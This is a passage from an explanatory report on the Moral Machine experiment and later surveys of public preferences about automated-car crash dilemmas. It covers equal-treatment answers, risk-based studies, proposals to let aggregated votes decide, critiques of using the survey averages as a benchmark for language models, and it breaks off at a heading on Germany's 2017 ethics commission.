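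After reweighting, the order and direction of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference about pedestrians and passengers. This is good evidence that the main American results are not simply due to having too many young men in the sample. But the method assumes that the older women who played resemble the older women who did not, and people who seek out a game about fatal car crashes may differ from their neighbours in ways that age and income do not capture. Awad and colleagues call this "a strong assumption" and note that they did not reweight the results for the other 129 countries.

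Another problem with the worldwide averages is that nobody agrees on what a representative sample of the world would be. Counting every user equally gives more weight to countries where the site was popular, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Counting every country equally would give Luxembourg the same weight as India. Weighting by population would let a few very large countries dominate. The researchers considered all three methods and found each justifiable but open to criticism. They counted users equally in the published averages.

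In other checks, the results hardly changed when the researchers looked only at each user's first full session, before the site had shown any feedback. They were also similar on phones and desktop computers, and regardless of the order of the dilemmas. Users who opened the written description of a dilemma had somewhat stronger preferences than those who relied on the drawings, so unclear pictures probably did not inflate the effects.

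### What the article asks of policymakers

Awad and colleagues argue that the public should be consulted. Automated cars, they say, will soon be on the roads and will inevitably face life-threatening dilemmas. Nobody knows how often, but they think this does not matter, since "we need to agree beforehand how they should be solved". They stress the word "we". In their view, engineers and ethicists should not settle the question alone, because citizens have to accept the answer, and so somebody has to find out what citizens expect.

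The step from rare dilemmas to an agreed solution is the weakest. A car's software will produce some outcome in a crash whether or not anyone has considered it, which is a good reason to do so in advance. But the agreed rule could be to brake hard, stay in lane and ignore who is in the way. People could adopt that rule without agreeing on whether a child's life should count for more than a pensioner's. The rarity of these dilemmas also matters, since a ministry with limited time may save more lives by improving how cars detect cyclists.

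"The Moral Machine experiment" argues that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of them. It cautions policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants, because the sample may not be representative. It also acknowledges that its scenarios were technologically unrealistic, since every death was certain and every character was perfectly recognisable.

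Elsewhere, "The Moral Machine experiment" goes further, calling the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young possible "building blocks" for machine ethics. It also warns governments that deny children special status of a "strong backlash that will inevitably occur" when a car sacrifices a child. This predicts how people will react to a real crash, but the survey had no question about that. Public anger after a child's death seems likely under any rule. The survey cannot show that people would be angrier if a car that ignored age killed a child than if a car killed a grandmother on purpose.

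Awad and colleagues set a stricter test of consensus in the version they submitted after peer review than in the printed article. They wrote that policymakers could not rely on global trends alone, because in a truly universal machine ethics "preferences should be shared by all people, in all countries". The printed article omits this passage and ends more hopefully, with the claim that relative agreement across broad regions suggests the "journey to consensual machine ethics is not doomed from the start".

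Members of the team later described the role of surveys more modestly. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues present surveys as one way to identify what citizens expect, and report discrepancies between the public, experts and citizens of different countries. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they write that what is popular is not always right, and compare their method to opinion polls and public comment periods, which add to what policymakers know about their constituents.

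The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* objects that moral disagreement calls for democratic participation, which "can't be reduced to box ticking". This is fair criticism of anyone who would copy the survey's averages into law. It has less force against the Moral Machine article's more modest claim that legislators should know what people think before they decide.

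### How much consensus the data contain

The best evidence for consensus is that the main preferences leaned the same way almost everywhere. When the researchers divided users by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion, every group on average favoured the same side on all nine attributes. Older users also favoured the young, although they were just the oldest quarter of a youthful sample. Together with the reweighting and the country data, these results make it reasonable to say that people like the site's users, when forced to choose, tend to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

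"The Moral Machine experiment" concludes from its comparison of groups that individual differences are "not essential information for policymakers". This does not follow, because the comparison shows only that disagreement does not run along demographic lines. Two women of the same age, income and religion can still disagree. Between a fifth and a quarter of decisions went against even the three strongest preferences. For gender, pedestrians and swerving, the splits ranged from 53–47 to 56–44, which is not a consensus in the ordinary sense.

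Agreement across countries on the direction of a preference is also too weak a test of consensus, as the result on social status shows. Respondents in all 130 countries favoured higher status over lower, and worldwide the preference was as strong as the one for lawful pedestrians. If such agreement were enough to make a preference a building block of machine ethics, there would be a global consensus that cars should kill a homeless person rather than an executive. Awad and colleagues leave status off their list of building blocks, noting that the preference varies considerably between countries, but they include the preference for the young, which they found also varies widely. They presumably treat the two differently because of a moral judgment, which the survey cannot supply, that age might be a legitimate reason for sparing someone and wealth is not.

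The data also don't show whether people would answer the same way after discussion or if the question were different. When Bigman and Gray (2020) added equal treatment as an answer in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, many respondents chose it.

Researchers still use the averages as a standard of human morality. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 10,000 such dilemmas to language models and measured the distance between each model's nine AMCEs and those of the 2018 users, counting a smaller distance as better alignment with human preferences. By that measure, a model that treated executives and homeless people alike would score worse than an otherwise identical model that favoured executives as much as the users did. Ng and Kasneci, who also test language models against the data, use the averages only as a description and caution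 that the preferences may reflect existing power structures within countries rather than informed consensus.

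## Surveys that changed the question

Moral Machine users could not say that a car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray tested how much this mattered. In April 2019 they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain through an online panel. The sample was meant to match each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, but older Americans were under-represented. Excluding 647 people who failed attention checks left 2,352.

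### An answer for equal treatment

The questions covered eight of the Moral Machine's nine attributes, one at a time, and left out the choice between humans and pets. By random assignment, 1,129 participants got two possible answers and 1,223 got three. In the longer version, the question about age ran roughly like this:

> How should self-driving cars be programmed? They could kill children to save elderly people, kill elderly people to save children, or treat the lives of both groups equally.

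Participants who had to choose between two answers leaned the same way as the Moral Machine's users. But when equal treatment was offered as a third answer, it was the most common choice on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The question about gender shows that a majority in a forced choice can be weak evidence of what people want. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When they could also choose to have the car treat both equally, 97.9% did, so at most 2.1% wanted it to favour either. Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, which were designed to differ only in the extra answer. Nearly everyone in the first majority therefore probably picked a side because the question required one. That majority was also far larger than in the Moral Machine, where 56% of decisions favoured women. Moral Machine users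 could consider other differences between the groups, such as who was crossing legally, whereas these participants had only gender to go by.

The third answer was the only one that did not mention killing, which gave it an unfair advantage. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study, with 843 American online workers, in which that answer said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic in question. Most participants still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status. Lawfulness was the main exception, with 53.1% now preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

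In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One would consider only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other would also consider age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This result is weaker than it looks, because the study was itself a forced choice. Someone who wanted cars to protect children but not to favor the rich had to choose between a car that ignored both age and status and one that considered both.

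Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between saving black people and saving white people. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They think the same caution applies to the characteristics the Moral Machine did include.

### The reply from the Moral Machine team

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* printed alongside the critique, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accept that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results, and that their users could not state outright that a characteristic should not count. But they argue that users could have shown this indirectly. Someone who wanted the car to ignore age could have decided every dilemma on other grounds, and if millions had done so, age would have ranked last.

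This defence proves only that users took age into account. The gender question suggests that people forced to choose will use a characteristic they would rather the car ignored.

Awad and colleagues' objection about wording is better. "Treat equally" sounds attractive, but the same policy could be described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They point out that on half of the questions, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the first study and the reworded second one. For age, it fell from 77.3% to 61.1%, according to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). The second study also used a convenience sample from one country, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

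The team then published data it had held back in 2018. After their 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with one slider for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a user who thought age should not matter could put it in the middle. Each slider started at a position based on the user's earlier decisions. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team answers from 585,531 people.

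| Preference | Moral Machine decisions for this side | Most common slider answer | Bigman and Gray, with equal treatment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 79% | Favour humans | Not asked |
| More lives over fewer | 75.5% | Favour more lives | Equal treatment not the most common answer |
| Young over old | 74.5% | Favour the young | 77.3% for equality, 61.1% after rewording |
| Lawful over unlawful | 67.5% | Favour the lawful | Equality most common, but 53.1% for the lawful after rewording |
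| Higher over lower status | 67.5% | Equality | Equality most common, 84.7% after rewording |
| Fit over large | 58% | Equality | Equality most common, 88.8% after rewording |
| Women over men | 56% | Equality | 97.9% for equality, 92.6% after rewording |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 55% | Equality | Equality most common |
| Staying on course over swerving | 53% | Equality | Equality most common |

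Awad and colleagues make their largest concession on social status, writing that users' choices may show an implicit bias against poorer victims and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. The evidence for this is good, because many users must have moved the slider away from a starting point that reflected their own decisions.

The slider results for age are harder to interpret. A starting position that already favoured the young may have kept some users from moving the slider, although the pattern was similar among those who did move it. The most common position may not have been the choice of a majority. Only people who had finished a game about fatal crashes and then volunteered to explain themselves saw the slider page.

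### What "equally" would make a car do

Bigman later joined Paulo and Kirchmair to examine a gap in the 2020 critique. A car that treats a man and a woman "equally" still has to hit one of them, and that answer doesn't determine which. Paulo and colleagues prefer to speak of impartiality, which they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial when certain considerations do not influence it. Excluding those considerations doesn't settle what the car should do, so it needs a further rule.

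Several such rules are impartial, and they lead to different deaths. A car heading for a woman could stay on course and kill her, toss a virtual coin between her and a man at the roadside, or alternate from one crash to the next. If it tossed a coin between one person and three, the three would be as likely to die as the one. Paulo and colleagues show with a further case that a single rule may not be enough:

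> An automated car is heading for a mother and her child. Both will die if it stays on course. Swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother.

If the car always stays on course, it kills both people. A rule of saving the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't specify which way. Choosing at random among all three outcomes kills both people a third of the time. The sensible policy seems to be to combine the last two approaches, so that the car rules out killing both people and then chooses at random between the other two outcomes.

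In November 2023, Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people recruited online to judge nine dilemmas each. The choice was between killing a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Participants could pick either victim or an impartial rule, and the killing was worded equally bluntly in all three answers. They chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. The rate was 76% when the rule was to stay on course, 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation.

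The type of victim mattered more than the rule. Participants chose an impartial answer in 90% of the gender dilemmas and 74% of the status dilemmas, but in only 41% of the age dilemmas, and in the other 59% they saved the child. Paulo and colleagues suggest that framing might explain the difference from the 2020 results, because their participants chose among specific rules, whereas Bigman and Gray asked directly about treating people "equally". Even if the 102 participants had been a random sample, the 41% would have a margin of error of up to ten points. The study casts doubt on the large majorities for ignoring age found in 2020, but it is too small to show that most people want cars to save the young.

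### When the deaths are only probable

In all these surveys, as in the Moral Machine, whoever the car hits is certain to die. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, reviews the objections to this assumption. They include the philosopher Himmelreich's argument that an accident is hardly unavoidable if the car can still make a controlled swerve, and that a car in a truly unavoidable accident has probably lost the control it would need to choose a victim.

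Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, replaced certain outcomes with uncertain ones in two experiments with 1,638 participants. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, describes the first, which used answers from 872 people. A pedestrian appears in front of a car. If the car brakes and stays in its lane, it has a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it swerves, it will miss the pedestrian but has either a 50% or an unknown chance of hitting a bystander. Some participants read about a human driver and others about an automated car.

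Someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths would want the car to brake in its lane when the pedestrian's risk was 20%, swerve when it was 80%, and have no preference when the pedestrian and the bystander each faced a 50% risk. Participants became more willing to swerve as the pedestrian's risk rose, but when the two risks were equal, they preferred the car to stay in its lane. According to the transport research group Mobility Lab, 70% wanted the driver to stay when the bystander's risk was unknown. When the pedestrian was in more danger than the bystander, 66% wanted an automated car to swerve, compared with 75% for a human driver.

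Meder and colleagues conclude that people see staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even where it does not minimise expected loss. In the second experiment, participants judged the car's behaviour after learning that it had hit someone, and this affected their view of swerving more than their view of staying. Some fear that one terrible crash could turn the public against automated cars. The result suggests that a crash would change people's judgement of a car less if it had braked in its lane than if it had swerved into a bystander.

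The Moral Machine had found almost no preference for staying on course. The results probably differ because a car that stayed on course in the later experiment was braking. In the Moral Machine the brakes had always failed, so staying on course meant doing nothing to help.

### Likelihood against severity

Meder and colleagues put one person at risk on each side, so their results cannot show how people would weigh a small chance of killing many against a large chance of killing one. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) addressed this question through three studies with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one dilemma.

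Krügel and Uhl began with the ordinary trolley case, in which 92% of participants would divert the trolley from five people onto one. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% would still divert it. Krügel and Uhl then raised that chance to 20%, 50% and 80%, and support for diverting the trolley fell with each increase, reaching 49% at the highest.

That last figure is close to what a simple calculation predicts. If the five live or die together, a 20% chance of death means

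0.2 × 5 = 1 expected death,

the same as the certain death of the person on the other track. Someone who counted expected deaths would have no reason to prefer either track, and participants split almost evenly. Because each person answered only once, the even split could also come from two camps following opposite rules.

In the third study, an empty self-driving car reached a narrow stretch of road with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The single worker always faced a 1% risk of an accident, while the risk to the five varied from 1% down to 0.2%. When the risks were equal, 90% of participants would endanger the single worker. That share fell as the risk to the five decreased, in much the same way as in the trolley cases. Replacing certainty with risk changed moral judgments only by degrees in these studies, although some critics had expected a change in kind.

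Small risks arise on every journey. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist drives closer to oncoming traffic, and over millions of trips, driving patterns like this determine the risk distribution, meaning how the remaining danger of traffic is shared among categories of road users. Krügel describes Google and Waymo patents on how a car could compare manoeuvres by the risks they impose, including those to people outside the car.

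Krügel and Uhl showed a representative online sample of 1,807 Germans a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move it left or right. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision, but participants tended to move the car away from the vehicle with more people in it and towards the one with fewer. In a follow-up test, 99 of 108 people identified the middle as the position with the lowest collision risk, so misunderstanding does not explain the result.

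To take invented numbers, suppose that on each trip an empty car in the middle position has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a car with five occupants and the same chance of hitting a car with one. If every crash kills everyone involved, a million trips bring two crashes and six deaths on average. Moving away from the five might lower the chance of hitting them to 0.5 in a million but raise the chance of hitting the single occupant to 2.5 in a million, which would mean three crashes but only five deaths. The German participants accepted trades like this, so a manufacturer that minimised collisions would not be following their preferences.

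The German respondents gave similar answers when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, which Krügel contrasts with the reluctance to buy self-sacrificing cars in the 2016 surveys. They also gave cyclists only slightly more room than a car with one occupant. However, they said only where the car should drive, not what they would buy. Moving a picture of a car a few centimetres also had no consequences for them, so buyers might want more protection than these answers suggest.

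Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, report similar results from an experiment with almost 11,000 participants in eight countries. The vast majority in every country gave up minimising the number of accidents in order to take severity into account, with little difference between countries. Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus will be easier to reach on the distribution of risk than on whom to hit in a crash. This is plausible, but people can agree that severity should count without agreeing on how much. A regulator choosing between one crash with five victims and four crashes with one victim each would still need to know how much weight to give severity.

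### Details that move the answer

Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe found that people's verdicts can depend on how a car behaves after a collision, even when that makes no difference to who dies. They gave 1,138 Americans a risky dilemma. For some participants, one of the two options specified that after a collision the car would stop, call the police and record what had happened. The accident was fatal either way, but these participants were more inclined to choose that option and rated it as more moral. A rule-maker relying on a survey that left out what happens after the crash might mistake a dislike of hit-and-run cars for a view about whom to spare.

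Researchers can also ask about the software's mistakes instead of its victims. An automated car's vision system assigns probabilities to what its camera picks up, and someone has to decide how cautious it should be when it is unsure. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, give the example of an object that is 60% likely to be empty street and 40% likely to be a dog. If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, the expected costs are

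treating it as street: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

treating it as a dog: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6,

and the car should assume a dog, although street is more likely. The usual method picks the likeliest object, which amounts to treating all mistakes as equally bad.

Between June 2019 and November 2020, Chan and colleagues collected 5,045 proposals from the public on how serious different mistakes would be. People who answered as passengers gave significantly different values from people who answered as outside road users, and women's answers differed from men's. The differences were large enough to affect how reliably a system would detect pedestrians near the car. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor reject using the values in real vehicles. Their survey avoids the unrealistic choice between victims, but someone still has to decide whether the passenger's view or the pedestrian's should prevail.

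### Which verdicts hold up

The preference for saving more lives has held up best across the surveys. People favored it on the sliders, and it was the only preference more popular than equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's first study. It also held when the scenarios involved small risks instead of certain deaths, though people weigh it against probability and do not treat it as absolute. The preference for humans over pets has support only from the sliders, because Bigman and Gray did not ask about it. Researchers have tested it much less than its place at the top of the 2018 ranking might suggest, though few people would expect further tests to overturn it.

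The preferences for women, for fit people and for those of higher status depend on forcing respondents to choose. When people can decline to weigh these characteristics, most do. A document that cited the Moral Machine as proof that the public wants cars to favour executives over homeless people would misrepresent public opinion, whether or not that opinion should decide the matter.

The surveys do not settle whether automated vehicles should consider age. A ministry could cite the 2018 decisions or the slider responses to support protecting the young, and Bigman and Gray to support ignoring age. The share of people who would ignore age was 77% when the question offered equality as a principle and 41% when it offered specific ways of choosing who dies. Answers about lawfulness are similarly unstable, and neither set of answers supports a claim of public moral consensus.

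The newest surveys have not settled these disputes. The eight-country experiment supports the representative German result on risk, but it did not ask participants to choose between a child and a pensioner. The 2025 study of impartiality agrees with Bigman and Gray on gender and status but differs on age, and its sample was less than a twentieth the size of theirs. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) went back to the original format in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, where they built a choice experiment around the trolley dilemma and drew lessons from it about adaptive software and legal liability.

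Respondents in this work came closest to consensus on something a car should not do, with 97.9% wanting cars to treat men and women equally. Research by De Freitas and Cikara, cited by Paulo and colleagues, similarly found that people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, even one they did not favour. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, found that people preferred to leave such outcomes to chance. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a 2023 study in the journal *AI and Ethics*, concludes that agreement on the right solution is unattainable and instead examines which behaviour is unacceptable. Rule-makers could use such findings to draft prohibitions, but they would still have to decide what a car should do when two permitted manoeuvres put different people at risk.

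## The proposal to let aggregated votes decide

A car that has braked and obeyed traffic laws may still have only two possible manoeuvres, each of which would hit somebody. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed settling such cases by vote. Three of them had also worked on the Moral Machine, and the team realised that the site's data could be used to automate decisions as well as to study people. Nobody can poll the public in the second before a crash, so they built a model that estimates how the public would vote.

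This proposal goes further than the four uses of a survey in a policy text, where an official reads the results and then decides what to write. Under the proposal, the car would act on the results directly, and the official would decide only whether to allow it.

### From clicks to a decision

The first of the method's four steps is to collect choices between pairs of outcomes. The team took 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, from the Moral Machine. It described each outcome with 23 numbers: one for whether the people in it are passengers or pedestrians, one for whether they are crossing legally, 20 for the count of each character type, and one for the total number of characters.

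The second step is to fit a model to each voter. The model has a weight for every feature, and an outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, written β · x. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model includes some randomness. The probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β · x − β · z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50% when the two scores are equal, 84% when they differ by one point and 98% when they differ by two. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

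The third step averages the weights of all N voters:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

In the fourth step, the car calculates β̄ · x for each option in a new dilemma and takes the one with the highest score.

For example, suppose that there are three voters, that only the numbers of adults and children killed matter, and that a car must hit either three adults or one child.

| | Weight per adult killed | Weight per child killed | Score for hitting three adults | Score for hitting one child |
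|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Ben | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Cleo | −1 | −8 | −3 | −8 |
| Average | −1 | −4 | −3 | −4 |

Ann and Ben would each probably choose to hit the child, but under the averaged model the car hits the three adults, because Cleo's strong feelings about children outweigh the milder views of the other two.

### What the 98% measures

This kind of reversal was rare in tests by Noothigattu and colleagues. They generated 3,000 dilemmas and compared the averaged model's choice with the result of an election among the 1.3 million separate voter models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

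The test does not show that the voter models match the voters. The researchers could not check this on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose in a dilemma they have never seen. They did check it on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. The fitted models produced the right group decision 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The real users made about 14 choices each, fewer than the number of weights in the model. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this may be too few to model individuals accurately, and point to later work that improved the predictions by pooling information across voters.

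They also prove a theorem about voting rules. Different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, so a designer would normally have to choose one and defend it. They show that, for a single model of this type, every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will accept the highest-scoring option as a winner. But the theorem applies only after the averaging. The averaged model treats Ann, Ben and Cleo as one person with moderate views who sometimes wavers, so the voting rules agree because the disagreement among the three has already been removed.

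### What the researchers claim

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that ethicists have debated principles for centuries without agreeing, but that machines can still make decisions by aggregating people's opinions. They say their system can arguably make "credible" decisions, but only in dilemmas that technical measures can't avoid and applicable law doesn't resolve. Ariel Procaccia, one of the team, was even more cautious in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Crowdsourced Morality Could Determine the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*: "We are not saying that the system is ready for deployment."

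They ask whether gender and profession should help determine who dies, but do not answer. Their features omit probabilities and degrees of injury. They call building in ethical or legal principles the most important task ahead.

They also admit that Moral Machine users may have been badly informed or careless, but believe that much of this noise cancels out in the later steps. In an earlier paper, which The Outline quoted in its report on the system, Conitzer and colleagues similarly hoped that a machine combining many people's moral views might be morally better than any one of those people, because individual mistakes would cancel out.

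Averaging removes mistakes that point in different directions but preserves mistakes that most people share. If a million users had the same bias against the poor, a model averaged over them would reproduce that bias very precisely.

### How much a minority gets

Cleo got her way because her weights were larger than the others'. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study a model in which nobody has that advantage, because every set of weights has the same overall size. The population is split into a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. They ask how often the minority gets its way in dilemmas where the groups disagree.

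Suppose that 70 people in 100 care only about sparing the larger group, and the other 30 care only about sparing the younger one. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and these two arrows are at right angles. The average has a weight of 0.7 on numbers and 0.3 on youth, which puts it about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow. If dilemmas of every kind are equally likely, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

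(angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority) = 23.2 / 90 ≈ 26%.

So 30% of the people win 26% of the disputes. The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. For a minority of 30%, the same formula gives:

| Share of all dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Share of those that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| One half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
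| Five sixths | 13% |

When two groups want nearly opposite things, the majority's weights cancel most of the minority's, and the result almost entirely reflects what the majority wants, so the minority loses the most influence where it has the most at stake.

Even so, "tyranny" is a harsh word for this result. As long as everyone answers honestly, averaging treats the minority better than majority voting does. If the same 100 people voted on each dilemma, the 70 would win every dispute.

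### Why people might lie

The stronger case against averaging is that it rewards dishonesty. In the example, the 70 people do not care about age, but they know that the other 30 will pull the average towards the young. They can cancel this by pretending to prefer the old. If they report a weight of 0.90 on numbers and −0.43 on youth, the averages are

numbers: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63

youth: 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.

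Youth no longer affects the decision, and the car does what the majority wants whenever voters disagree. The minority cannot get a better outcome by reporting different preferences.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. If the two groups reach a stable point, where neither could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. No stable point exists when the groups are close in size and want nearly opposite things.

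These are mathematical results about an imagined population. Moral Machine users had little reason to lie, because their answers would not control any car. If the answers did control real vehicles, people would have a reason to lie, and a cyclists' association or a carmaker could advise its supporters how to answer. The model also assumes that people know the size of each group and can report their weights directly, which is harder than choosing between two pictures. Feffer and colleagues maintain that the problem would persist in a more varied population, but they do not estimate its size in a real one.

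### Sharing out the decisions

The main alternative Feffer and colleagues consider is random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, since anyone's answers might be the ones that count, and a minority of 30% wins 30% of disputes on average. But economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance, and one doubted that it suits momentous social decisions. Another option is to take the median of each weight instead of the mean. An individual then has no reason to lie, but in the two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better formula would not be enough, and that people may also need ways to debate and reconcile their conflicting values.

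In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) propose voting rules meant to give groups a fair share of decisions without a lottery. A fixed bloc of 51% can win every vote in a long series decided by majority. Under the proposed rules, 30% of voters who always agree should get their way in at least about 30% of decisions. The researchers tested the rules on the Moral Machine data by fitting a model to each country's answers and having these models vote on new dilemmas. When the countries' preferences were not already very similar, the rules spread the benefits more evenly than a single worldwide model did. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

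Taking turns makes sense when a university department hires staff, which is one of their examples. If a fifth of the department works on a topic, it is reasonable for one in five new hires to work on it too. Taking turns is much harder to defend in crashes. Two cars could face identical dilemmas on the same day and hit different people because it was the minority's turn to decide the second crash. The family of the person killed in that crash could fairly ask why it depended on an earlier accident in another town. A lottery would avoid that complaint, but a stranger's opinions would still determine who died.

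### Can votes show what is right?

Even with a fair formula and honest voters, some philosophers would object to treating the result as ethical guidance. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) warn against the naturalistic fallacy, which is inferring what people ought to do from facts about what they do or think. One cannot argue, for example, that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. By the same reasoning, an average of eighteen million survey responses is a fact about people's choices and does not establish what vehicles ought to do.

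A designer could try to get from survey results to ethical rules by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences people actually have. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Keeping the worst preferences out of the data doesn't solve the problem. The Moral Machine survey did not include race, so a car based on its results would give race no weight. But leaving race out was itself an ethical choice, and nobody evaluated the remaining preferences in the same way.

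In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) similarly objects that researchers use survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Engineers can test an image classifier against known correct labels, but testing a system on the Moral Machine data measures only how closely it matches the average respondent. Calling a closer match "more ethical" substitutes popularity for ethics. LaCroix fears that this substitution will become permanent, letting a company call its car ethical because it scores well on trolley cases.

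LaCroix also calls the practice a category mistake, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear answer. This argument is less useful to a regulator, since some crash policies may be better than others even if none is clearly right.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) adds that an ethics test needs true answers to check against, and philosophers dispute whether moral truths exist. Even if they do, no set of examples can cover every rare situation on the road. The voting system has the same weakness, since it scores any outcome that its 23 numbers can describe, including outcomes unlike any its voters considered.

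The proxy charge applies only partly to Noothigattu and colleagues. They start from the premise that there are no agreed moral principles, so they do not mistake the votes for moral truth. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker likewise note that the team never equates a "credible" decision with an ethical one. But the hope that moral mistakes will cancel out when votes are aggregated makes sense only if there is a right answer.

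### The reply from participation

The best defence of the system is that aggregated votes have authority for the same reason an election result does, because the people who must live with the decision took part in making it. This defence does not depend on the votes being morally correct, just as an election result does not show that the winner's programme is correct. It still needs an "ought", that people bound by a rule should have a say in it. This is a principle of fair procedure that critics of the naturalistic fallacy can accept, and it does not require machines to copy whatever people do.

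LaCroix considers a similar reply from someone who denies that moral facts exist and wants machines to maximise social acceptability. LaCroix accepts that the Moral Machine data would then be the right tool, and objects only that many researchers believe they are measuring something else. This objection would be much weaker against a government that said openly that it was counting opinions.

Participation can justify a vote only if the right people took part on fair terms, and the Moral Machine does not meet that standard. Its users were a convenience sample, and they could not propose a third option, hear opposing arguments or reverse the result at a later election.

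A better vote could avoid some of these faults. Several of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, on a version of the method for deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, whom Noothigattu and colleagues describe as well informed and unusually thoughtful. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. This vote has a much more plausible claim to legitimacy, because the voters knew the work and had a stake in it. A similar vote on traffic would be far harder to organise, because everyone who uses a street is affected.

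### The same data as a yardstick for language models

Grading language models by their distance from the Moral Machine averages assumes that the average is worth imitating. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) scored three models this way in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. GPT-4o came closest, at a distance of 0.85, and Llama 2 was furthest, at 1.23. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares specially trained models with the same aggregate judgments. When Kim, Kwon and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a progressive person, it switched from favouring people of higher status to favouring those of lower status, which the researchers treat as a departure from human preferences. They also say that the human averages reflect a "common consensus", although the original users were closely divided over gender.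 They cite LaCroix's criticism as a reason to test more kinds of dilemma, but that criticism would apply however many they added. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* is more careful, and specifies that its score measures closeness to the site's mostly Western users, not to a universal moral standard.

### No known adopter

As far as is known, no government has written vote aggregation into a collision rule and no manufacturer has built it into a car. Chandak and colleagues still list the vehicle system among proofs of concept in a March 2025 version of their paper. A ministry that adopted the system as it stands would have to defend a specific number for how much a doctor's life counts relative to a homeless person's. If it deleted those weights, it would be deciding for itself which of the public's preferences should count.

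## Germany's ethics commission of 2017 and the law of 2021

A driverless car programmed to value a child's life above a pensioner's does not qualify for an operating permit in Germany. Parliament added this rule to the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The rule came from an advisory document that a government commission published in June 2017, more than a year before the Moral Machine results appeared in *Nature*.

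### How the commission worked

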